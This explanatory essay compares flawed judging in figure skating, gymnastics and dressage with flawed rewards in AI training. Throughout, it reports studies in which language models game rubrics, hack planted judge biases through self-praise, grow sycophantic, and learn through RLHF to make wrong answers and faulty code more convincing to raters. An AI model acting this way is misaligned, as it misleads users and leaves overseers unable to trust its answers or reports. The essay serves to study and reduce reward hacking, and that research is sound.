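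One possible reason for the difference is the number of criteria in the rubrics. *Autorubric* used about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical prompts had about 26 each, which gives a policy many more chances to earn points by adding sentences. Nobody has tested this directly by training the same model on long and short rubrics for the same questions.

### A code that the policy doesn't read

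Mahmoud and colleagues' policy had no access to the rubrics during training. It received only a score for each response, and every question had a different rubric. It could learn habits that earned points across many rubrics, such as adding more facts or a disclaimer, but it could not look up point values and calculate the best response, as a coach can when choosing jumps.

The rubrics would have helped a great deal. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria for a medical question into the original model's instructions, the panel's average score for its responses rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the criteria in its instructions, the model trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38.

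They also turned this comparison into a warning signal. At each checkpoint, the policy writes responses with access to the rubric, and the developer measures how likely the policy would be to write the same text without it. If training is working, this probability should rise. Under the weak verifier, it stopped rising at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked, although no problem was visible in the training reward. The developer doesn't need a panel to use this method, but it can't detect rubric-design failure, because it treats responses written to the rubric as the ideal.

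*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model can read the rubric, much as a coach can read a sport's scoring code. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. Claude Opus then read each rubric and wrote the highest-scoring answer it could, with no further training. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of this. One of the rubrics gave full credit on a criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug didn't work. Claude Opus gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

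On the main set of 150 questions, Claude Opus found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the rubric. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, because these were designed to press for unsupported conclusions. The rate of exploitation is also hard to measure, because it depends on which AI system judges whether an answer is honest. Qin and colleagues had three systems judge the same answers to 45 rubrics, with the scores unchanged, and measured rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

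## Do performers learn to hide faults from the judge?

A skater who falls on a quad Lutz can keep 8.6 points without hiding anything, because the scoring code allows it. Other gains depend on the judges missing a fault. The panel's camera may not show that a jump is short of rotation, or a rater may not have time to find an error in a language model's answer. Changing the code won't help in these cases, because it already penalises the fault.

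Sometimes a missed fault is just luck. It becomes a training problem when performers change in ways that make their faults harder to notice.

### When hiding a fault pays

Suppose a gymnast wobbles after a difficult turn on beam, a medium fault with a 0.3 deduction. She could switch to an easier turn, which would lower her difficulty score by 0.2, or sweep her arms so that the wobble looks like choreography. If judges see through the disguise one time in three, she loses 0.1 on average, so it is her best short-term option. Learning to do the turn without a wobble would be better still, but it might take months. If judges caught the disguise more than two times in three, she would lose less by switching to the easier turn.

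*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF can create the same incentive. In the paper's model, the rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two performances by how good each seems. Even with unlimited comparisons, training then favours whatever seems best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an AI system installs software while a user reads its log. If the installation fails, the system can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Suppose the user believes that a log without errors means success eight times out of ten. A failure with a clean log then earns 80% of the reward for a success, while a failure with a visible error earns nothing.

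Lang and colleagues show that if the policy RLHF favours is worse than the best available one, it must lead raters to overestimate it more ("deceptive inflation"), give up some real quality to make a better impression ("overjustification"), or both. Filling the log with needless detail is an example of overjustification. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater. It doesn't require the system to intend to deceive or to work out what the rater wants.

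### What the skating panel can see

A technical panel can only call what its replay shows. In 2019 the replay came from a single camera to the right of the judges, according to NBC Sports' *Four Continents Reporter's Notebook* (2019), while television viewers saw the same jumps from several other angles. Christy Krall, one of Vincent Zhou's coaches, said that poor equipment had led to bad calls against many skaters. George Rossano, an American judge and replay operator, said that a panel that isn't sure gives the skater the benefit of the doubt. Under that practice, a skater loses no points for a shortfall that is hard to see.

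Faults at take-off may be harder still to catch. In pre-rotation, a skater turns on the ice before leaving it and so rotates less in the air. Calls for this are rare, according to NBC Sports. A post in the Golden Skate forum thread *The Underrotated Jumps of Evgenia Medvedeva* says the ISU's 2016–17 handbook allowed panels to review a faulty take-off only at normal speed.

The evidence is testimony, some of it from people with an interest in the calls. The panel had just ruled three of Zhou's jumps short, which reduced the base value of each by about 30%. Neither Krall nor Rossano gave a figure for how often panels miss a shortfall, and neither accused skaters of placing their jumps to suit the camera. But a skater can benefit without doing that. If a flawed take-off never loses her any points, she and her coach have little reason to spend a season correcting it.

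Another Golden Skate thread, *2025 NHK Trophy*, includes a summary of coaches' remarks. One coach sympathised with judging panels because broadcasting schedules force them to decide quickly. Another declined to assess a skater's jumps without knowing which camera angle the panel had.

### Horses' heads and mouths

Researchers have measured what judges see and miss in dressage, a sport in which a rider guides a horse through set movements and judges mark the performance. Under guidelines from the international equestrian federation (FEI), the horse's nose should be slightly in front of a vertical line. Many riders pull the nose further in, towards the chest, which may give them more control.

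*Prevalence of Different Head-Neck Positions in Horses Shown at Dressage Competitions* (Kienapfel, Link and König v. Borstel, 2014) recorded the head positions of 355 horses during warm-up and found 69% with the nose behind the vertical. It also followed 171 horses from the warm-up into the competition. Of those ridden with the nose more than ten degrees behind the vertical in warm-up, only 23% at the lower levels and 7% at the higher levels were still ridden that way in front of the judges.

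Riders evidently knew what the judges wanted to see. Judges mark only the competition ride, so a horse that carries its head correctly in that ride has met the requirement, and its rider is not quite hiding a fault in the performance. But the judges don't see how the rider prepared the horse. Horses with the nose behind the vertical showed more signs of conflict, such as swishing their tails or chewing with an open mouth, and the number of these signs in warm-up had no detectable effect on the marks.

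The number of signs of conflict during the competition ride had no significant effect on marks either, although the judges could see them. Horses with their noses behind the vertical got lower marks at the lower levels but not at the higher ones. The higher-level finding is weak because only about three of those ninety rides had the nose far behind the vertical in competition. A single observer recorded both the head positions and the signs of conflict, so expectations could have influenced the counts.

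The share of Olympic horses with the nose behind the vertical rose from 45% in 1992 to 71% in 2008, according to *Hyperflexing the horse's neck*, a review by König von Borstel, Kienapfel and colleagues (2024). One study in the review found that elite horses got higher marks the further back they carried the nose, but another linked the position, together with signs of conflict, to lower marks. The review suggests that training in this position produces more exaggerated movements, which judges reward. If so, riders are mainly exploiting what judges like, and the judges overlook a fault they can see. The review adds that some judges have recently become stricter.

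Tight nosebands come closer to concealment. A noseband is a strap around the horse's jaw. *No More Evasion* notes that the FEI's dressage handbook lists an open mouth as an evasion, a fault that suggests the horse is resisting the rider. A tight enough strap keeps the mouth shut even if the horse is uncomfortable. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Noseband Tightening on Horses' Behavior*, horses in the tightest nosebands almost stopped licking, chewing and yawning, and swallowed half as often, while their heart rates and eye temperatures indicated stress. When the researchers removed the bridles, the horses licked, yawned and swallowed more than they had at the start.

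*Noseband Use in Equestrian Sports* found that 44% of competition horses in dressage and eventing wore a noseband this tight, with no room for a standard gauge underneath. More recent studies have found fewer, according to *Using an Equine Cadaver Head to Investigate Associations Between Sub-Noseband Space*. *Practice of Noseband Use and Intentions towards Behavioural Change in Dutch Equestrians* mentions that riders use tight nosebands to gain more control as well as to improve the judges' impression of the horse's "submission". The experiment measured the horses' reactions, not judges' marks, so the size of any scoring advantage is unknown.

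### Wrong answers that convinced raters

AI researchers can test directly whether training makes faults harder to notice, by asking people to judge a model's responses from before and after RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models of about seven billion parameters, small even then. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

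For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

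| Task and source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong responses that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

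The share of responses that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. They argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the raters' tests more often.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong responses misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be responsible, rather than a general tendency of training to make responses more persuasive.

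The raters had only three minutes, while a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read properly. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on about 40% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The programming result is less surprising than the others because the reward was designed to copy the raters' shortcut.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

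Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. Raters can easily miss it, because someone with a false belief will probably think an answer confirming it is correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models favour agreement. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

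Their theory also predicts how training responds. In the simplest case, where every agreeing response earns g more than every correcting one, it gives:

share agreeing after training = p × e^(βg) / (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share that agreed before training and β is the strength of the optimisation. If 30% of responses agreed at first, the share rises to 41% when βg is 0.5 and to 76% when βg is 2. The share falls when g is negative. Shapira and colleagues checked this by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. When they generated more responses per prompt, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others.

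But much of the sycophancy in today's models appears before preference training, the stage that includes RLHF. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it on example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Shapira's theory allows for this, since increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others.

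Different kinds of sycophancy also arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that pretrained models already give weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it comes from a professor. Models mostly start giving way to a user's objections later in training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This behaviour was present after fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

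*PARROT* (2025) reports that models differ by up to twentyfold in how often they follow a false assertion, with GPT-5 following only 4%. Training models to be warm can make the problem worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when a user's false belief was added to a question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'.

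Users' ratings may discourage developers from correcting a model's tendency to agree with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. It was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree strongly. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. The accuracy-first version got lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than the others.

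However, participants did not rate the strongly agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one. They seem to have penalised firmness without rewarding extra flattery. They also rated conversations about opinions and writing, whereas the researchers had measured accuracy on factual questions, so they may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its corrections.

### Would slower or better-informed judges solve the problem?

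Giving judges more time helps if a careful judge could find the fault, but Wen's experiment suggests that it may not be enough. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet the resulting policy misled raters more than before. The test is imperfect because the reward model only approximated those people's judgement and the raters at the end were still limited to three minutes. The raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540, of the 600 allowed) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

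Better information had a clearer effect in Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, so its errors came from its instructions, not its training. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the five conversations alone did not teach participants whether the model was reliable.

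A developer who can supply the truth for every response can use it as the reward instead of raters' judgements. For other tasks, checking a sample may still show raters which kinds of response to distrust. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by hiding faults if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about what she can't see. They call that case unrealistic, but partial knowledge can help too. In their small experiments, performance improved when the training procedure accounted for what the rater couldn't see.

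Questioning the model is a less reliable check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may treat a request to reconsider as a sign that it was wrong, and defer to a person who is mistaken. If so, a changed answer is weak evidence of which answer was right.

Knowing about a fault is also no use if the judge doesn't act on it. In *Regulatory Integrity and Welfare in Horse Sport*, a critical commentary, Uldahl and Mellor (2025) argue that dressage judges often give high scores to horses that show signs of pain, although they are supposed to penalise those signs. Uldahl and Mellor attribute this to judging criteria that don't make the horse's welfare a priority, so giving judges more time to watch would not change the marks.

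More cameras, or machines that measure rotation, would probably change some calls in skating. NBC Sports reported that better cameras for major events could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that they might also expose pre-rotation that panels rarely call. Nosebands are cheaper to check because an official can inspect the strap itself. *No More Evasion* reported that the FEI was expected to introduce a standard measuring tool in 2025. A steward with a gauge can tell in seconds whether a noseband is too tight, although no judge can see what the horse would have done with a looser one.

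## Which judging flaws will a trained AI system find and exploit?

A judge's bias can put the wrong person on the podium without changing how people skate. For example, a judge might give skaters from her own country an extra point whatever they do, which gives them no reason to change their programmes. But if she gives the extra point for an arm above the head, skaters will have a reason to raise their arms, so her bias can affect how they skate as well as who wins.

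The bias term in the earlier equation therefore has two parts:

score = quality + fixed bias + controllable bias + noise

Fixed bias depends on things settled before the performance, such as a name, a nationality or a place in the starting order, while controllable bias depends on what the performer does. When a coach compares two programmes for the same skater, fixed bias adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

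Which judging flaws someone can exploit depends on what they control and how far ahead they plan. A gymnast's coach, rather than the gymnast, chooses her place in a team's line-up, and a performer who can't change her reputation on the day may be able to do so over three seasons. Even a scoring bonus that a skater can't change can affect her tactics, since she may choose a safe triple over a quad if the bonus puts her well ahead.

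### How a constant bonus disappears in training

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training procedure compares each score with the average of its group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the formula:

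advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows four responses to one prompt. In the third column, the judge scores them accurately. In the fourth, it adds 0.2 to every score, perhaps because the prompt names an author it favours. In the last, it adds 0.2 only to the score of response B, which ends with an assurance to the user that everything has been covered.

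| Response | Deserved score | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, 0.2 added to all | Advantage, 0.2 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.26 | −1.26 | −1.67 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.63 | −0.63 | +0.33 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.33 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.26 | +1.26 | +1.00 |

Adding 0.2 to every score also raises the mean by 0.2, so subtracting the mean cancels the bonus. When only B gets the bonus, training encourages B instead of discouraging it, and does so as strongly as it encourages C, which is a better answer.

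Dividing by the standard deviation removes a second kind of fixed bias. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this step cancels any scaling applied to a whole group. A judge who halved every mark on a certain topic would produce the same advantages as one who didn't.

The cancellation also happens outside GRPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. According to *Le Critique* (2026), subtracting some other baseline from each reward leaves the average direction of training unchanged if the baseline carries no information about the next word the policy writes beyond what the text so far gives. A bonus for a name in the prompt meets that condition.

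A fixed bonus can still harm training if scores have a ceiling. If the maximum is 1.0, a bonus of 0.6 would raise all four responses in the table to that maximum. *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a short proof that every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The order in which a judge sees responses can lead it to favour one member of a group over another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a judge that compares responses in pairs. It scored 75.8 on a test of instruction-following with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another. The paper's training procedure randomises the order when it collects rewards. This turns the bias into noise, which slows learning but doesn't push the policy in any particular direction. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge at first favoured the second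 response, but after it was trained further, it chose each position about equally often.

GRPO can make a small controllable bias as powerful as a large one. If four responses all deserve 0.8 and one gets a bonus of 0.02, its advantage is +1.73 and the others' is −0.58. A bonus of 0.2 gives the same figures, because the bonus is the only difference between the scores and GRPO rescales differences within the group. *EFRame* (2025) warns about this effect when a reward combines correctness with side signals such as length. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, length alone determines which ones training encourages. In practice, an LLM judge's scores are noisy, and a bias much smaller than the noise would have little effect.

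### When does a scoring rule reward real effort?

A judge can't avoid the problem by ignoring everything performers control, since the marks would then give nobody a reason to improve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues make the same point formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. A reward that never varies is therefore unhackable, but it is useless for training.

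In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examine when a scoring rule can make real effort worthwhile. Their paper is part of strategic classification, the study of how people respond to rules that grade them. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to a student's test score and an hour of cheating adds 3. If her grade depends only on the test, she does best by cheating, however much the test counts.

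Now the teacher adds homework. An hour of study also raises the homework mark by 2, but cheating on the test does not. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 4 to the student's total and an hour of cheating adds 3. She does better by studying as long as the homework counts more than half as much as the test, even though cheating is still the fastest way to raise her test mark.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's version, she can also copy homework answers, again for 3 marks an hour. Studying is still her best choice if the marks are weighted equally. But if both kinds of cheating earned 5 marks an hour, 24 minutes of each would earn her the same marks as an hour of study and leave her 12 minutes. No weighting could then make studying her best choice. They show that, in general, if some mix of other actions produces at least the same marks for less effort, no rule under which higher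 marks always help can get people to choose the desired action. If no such mix exists, a simple weighted sum of the marks can.

New rubric criteria help if they separate good answers from padded ones. Criteria of the kind that dominated Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics are a weak test of quality, because a policy can meet many of them by adding text.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluators don't score. They treat flattery and needless length as cases where evaluators give a quality too much weight. Their proof assumes that the system has a fixed amount of effort and that work on one quality never improves another. The second assumption fails for Kleinberg and Raghavan's student, whose studying improves two marks at once. Checking a medical answer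 for errors might likewise improve qualities that the rubric leaves out, so neglect of unscored qualities is less inevitable than Wang and Huang suggest.

The student also knows the grading rule and all her options. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who only partly understand the rule. A policy in training usually doesn't see the rubric, and it can't be rewarded for self-praise until it happens to write some.

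### Planting known biases in a judge

Wang and colleagues measured how long this takes by adding a known bias to an LLM judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the medical conversations of HealthBench. One judge scored each response against its rubric. A second judge checked for a single feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. They used the first judge's score to measure quality. In a check on 24 training steps, that score differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

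The four planted biases favoured particular words, a kindly tone, a three-part format or praise for the response itself. The researchers tested each bias with two sets of prompts, for a total of eight training runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

They also looked for a way to predict the starting point. During the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run, they calculated an odds ratio for each feature:

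odds ratio = odds of the feature in good responses / odds of the feature in other responses

If 20% of good responses contain self-praise, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If 30% of poor responses contain it, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor responses than in good ones.

| Prompts and favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
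|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, kindly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct, kindly tone | Not reported | No hacking |
| HealthBench, three-part format | Not reported | No hacking |

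Within each set of prompts, a lower odds ratio went with a later start. If the two were unrelated, this pattern would appear in both sets about one time in 36.

The explanation that Wang and colleagues suggest is that training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. In the example with four responses, suppose that C and D end with good wishes and that the judge gives no credit for them. Training still makes C and D more likely, so good wishes become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

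change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with each response's growth in probability

If the four responses start at 25% each, and a training step raises C and D to 30% and lowers the other two to 20%, the share of responses with good wishes rises from 50% to 60%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a very small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion too. When they were right 25% of the time, the same as random guessing, or 10% of the time, they had almost no effect by the end of training. The reward had no flaw, but the habit of following suggestions spread because it often accompanied correct answers. In Wang and colleagues'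 experiment, a feature that spread this way would earn the model the bonus more often, which would speed up discovery of the bonus.

The odds ratio is still a shaky predictor. Wang and colleagues repeated two of their runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the pattern held. But both times the three-part format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet hacking began more than 180 steps later on VerInstruct. The two sets of prompts differed, so this doesn't contradict the pattern within each set, but a developer couldn't use an odds ratio from one task to predict when hacking will start in another.

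A feature's rarity may matter more than its odds ratio. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two runs without hacking, since few responses to VerInstruct's instructions end with kind wishes and few medical answers follow a strict three-part format. If one response in a thousand has a feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain an example, and the policy can't learn about the bonus from the other groups. Rarity alone could also explain why self-praise took so long to spread. A researcher could separate the two explanations by planting features that are equally rare at the start but differ in how often they accompany good answers.

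These two runs count against the simplest prediction from sport, that performers will exploit any bias they can control. But the policy could find its bonus only by chance, whereas a coach can read the rulebook. The policy might have found the bonus if training had lasted longer.

### Biases that are hard to exploit

A system that has found a bias may still take time to exploit it fully. In most of the runs, the share of responses with the favoured feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start of hacking. On HealthBench, the favoured words went from 20% of responses to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

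Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's ability to produce each feature. When they asked the untrained model for each one, it produced the format in 66% of 300 attempts and the other three in 95% to 100%. Similarly, any junior skater can raise an arm, but a quadruple jump takes years to learn.

A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster; it took about 140 steps at all three bonus sizes. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits how much extra reinforcement a larger bonus can give. A larger bonus did help the policy find the favoured words, which reached 20% of responses at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0.

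The most harmful bias was one that the model began to exploit late. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score on that test from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bias towards particular words or a kindly tone, the score rose only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, and with a bias towards self-praise it fell to 36.1. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the model exploiting the self-praise bias.

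### What judged sports predict

The findings from sport can now serve as predictions about training, but for some of them researchers have examined only the judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), for example, found that recent judges of images and text still favour certain positions, longer answers and their own output. That result doesn't show which of these preferences a policy would learn to exploit.

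A gymnast chooses how hard her routine is, but in AI training the user sets the question, and GRPO compares only responses to the same question. If an LLM judge is generous towards hard questions, this adds the same amount to each response's score and cancels out. A policy can still choose a more ambitious answer, such as a research plan with more experiments, and a judge that gives credit for ambition might encourage this.

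Judges differ in whether they reward added content. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested whether five judges preferred an answer or a padded version of it. Three favoured the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. A policy trained against Claude might therefore gain less from padding, unless the rubric rewards it.

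Studies of both human and LLM judges suggest that a trained system can learn to conceal its mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar result for LLM judges that have no correct answer to compare with, when a model trains against its own attempts.

| Flaw in sport | Prediction for AI training | Status |
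|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Policies learn to write praise or credentials for themselves | Supported for praise (Wang and colleagues); untested for credentials |
| Order | With random order, a judge's preference for one position doesn't change what the policy learns | Untested, but follows from the arithmetic |
| National bias | An equal bonus for every response from the judge's model family has no effect, but a bonus for the family's style spreads that style | First part untested, but follows from the arithmetic; second part untested |
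| Difficulty | Policies give more ambitious answers than the question needs | Untested |
| Countable content | Policies add items that earn credit, even when the answer gets worse | Supported, though not for every rubric |
| Concealment | Faults become harder for the judge to notice | Supported for people and LLM judges |

None of the six has been contradicted so far, but the supported ones all concern controllable bias. In all eight of their runs, Wang and colleagues planted a feature that the policy could produce, so they had no fixed bias for comparison. An experiment on a bonus that is the same across a whole group would mostly check the software, because the arithmetic already makes the result almost certain.

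The prediction about style is more worth testing, because LLM judges' preference for their own family seems to be partly fixed and partly controllable. A developer could train copies of one policy against judges from two families, with the same rubrics and no names in the prompts. If each copy's writing became more like that of its judge's family, the copies would be exploiting this preference, which is the closest equivalent in AI training to national bias.

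## Do larger panels and discarded extreme marks correct biased judging?

A judge's national bias can deprive a skater of a medal, although she can't train to exploit it. Sports federations deal with this bias mainly by appointing several judges and discarding the highest and lowest marks. AI developers can do much the same by having several LLM judges score each response.

### How large is national bias?

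Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, compared judges' marks with the panel's median at 21 major competitions. Judges disagree less about excellent routines than about mediocre ones, so they expressed bias as a fraction of the typical judging error for a routine of that quality. In men's artistic gymnastics, judges marked their compatriots higher by 0.43 of a typical error, and by 0.68 for the top eight finalists, a bonus of 0.06 to 0.15 points. In women's artistic gymnastics, the bias was 0.28 of a typical error, rising to 0.55 in finals. Trampoline judges showed no national bias.

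The worst individual judges had a bias two or three times the size of a typical judging error, which is 0.30 to 0.45 points on a men's routine that deserves 9.0.

All-around finals rank gymnasts on their total score across the apparatus. In these finals, judges marked compatriots in 330 of the 1,990 routines. When Heiniger and Mercier removed those marks, the ranking changed in 42% of the finals, but the medallists changed in only one. The 42% overstates the harm from bias, because removing a fair judge's mark would also reorder some closely matched gymnasts.

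Skating judges at the 2026 Winter Olympics showed the same tendency. Lev Akabas, of the sports business publication Sportico, found that judges scored their compatriots 1.93 points higher than other judges did in the short programmes and 3.34 points higher in the long ones. Across all events, 49 of the 59 judges who marked their own country's skaters favoured them, according to BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*. If each judge had been equally likely to mark compatriots high or low, the chance of at least 49 favouring them would be less than one in a million. Some of these judges may sincerely prefer the style of skating taught in their own country. Each panel had nine judges, so one judge's 3.34-point bonus would raise a plain average by only about 0.37 points.

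### Judges who offset or reinforce one another

The effect of one biased judge also depends on how the others respond. Heiniger and Mercier cite a 2006 study by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who found that ski jumping judges offset their colleagues' national bias, whereas figure skating judges reinforced it, apparently by trading votes.

If one of five judges adds half a point for a compatriot, the panel's average rises by 0.1. If the other four each take off 0.125, the average returns to where it was. If one of them instead adds half a point in exchange for a later favour, the average rises by 0.2 in total.

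Zitzewitz connected the difference to how the two sports chose their judges. Biased judges were less likely to be picked for the Olympics in ski jumping, which chose judges centrally, and more likely to be picked in skating, where national federations chose them. Officials quoted in BuzzFeed News' *the edge* described the same incentive in skating. Tim Gerber, a former American skater, said that if a judge displeased her federation, it would "just remove them and appoint a different judge". Two sports are too few to prove that selection is the cause, especially since skating also leaves more to judges' taste.

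Vote trading makes it less obvious that a larger panel is better. One biased judge has less influence on a panel of nine than on a panel of five, but the larger panel also gives her more judges to trade votes with. Heiniger and Mercier doubt that gymnastics should enlarge its panels, partly for this reason and partly because the extra judges might be less accurate and would include more people from the gymnasts' own countries.

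### What a discarded mark can still do

A biased judge can still influence a trimmed mean, because even when her mark is the highest and is discarded, it affects which of the other marks count.

If five judges honestly mark a performer 8.3, 8.4, 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6, officials drop the 8.3 and the 8.6, and the other three marks average 8.43. If one of the judges who would have given 8.4 gives the performer, a compatriot, 9.0 instead, officials drop the 8.3 and the 9.0. The 8.6 now counts, and the average of 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 is 8.50.

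| Marks | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.4 |
| One judge gives 9.0 instead of 8.4 | 8.56 | 8.50 | 8.5 |
| One judge gives 10.0 instead of 8.4 | 8.76 | 8.50 | 8.5 |
| Two judges give 9.0 instead of 8.3 and 8.4 | 8.70 | 8.70 | 8.6 |

Trimming limits how far a lone judge can shift the score, because once her mark is the highest, raising it further has no effect. If two judges work together, the trimmed mean in this example is no better than the plain mean, because officials discard only one of the two 9.0s.

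The second judge adds 0.20 to the trimmed mean, three times what the first added alone. A biased judge therefore has a strong reason to look for a partner. Zitzewitz thought both sports discarded too many marks, and that this might have contributed to the vote trading in skating.

Heiniger and Mercier draw the opposite conclusion for gymnastics. They recommend discarding the two highest and two lowest marks, or using the median, so that it would take more than two allied judges to get an inflated mark counted. Which advice is better depends largely on whether judges act alone or together. Heiniger and Mercier did not test for vote trading, but they found that judges don't significantly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals, which suggests that most of the bias is a bonus for gymnasts from the judge's own country.

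### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

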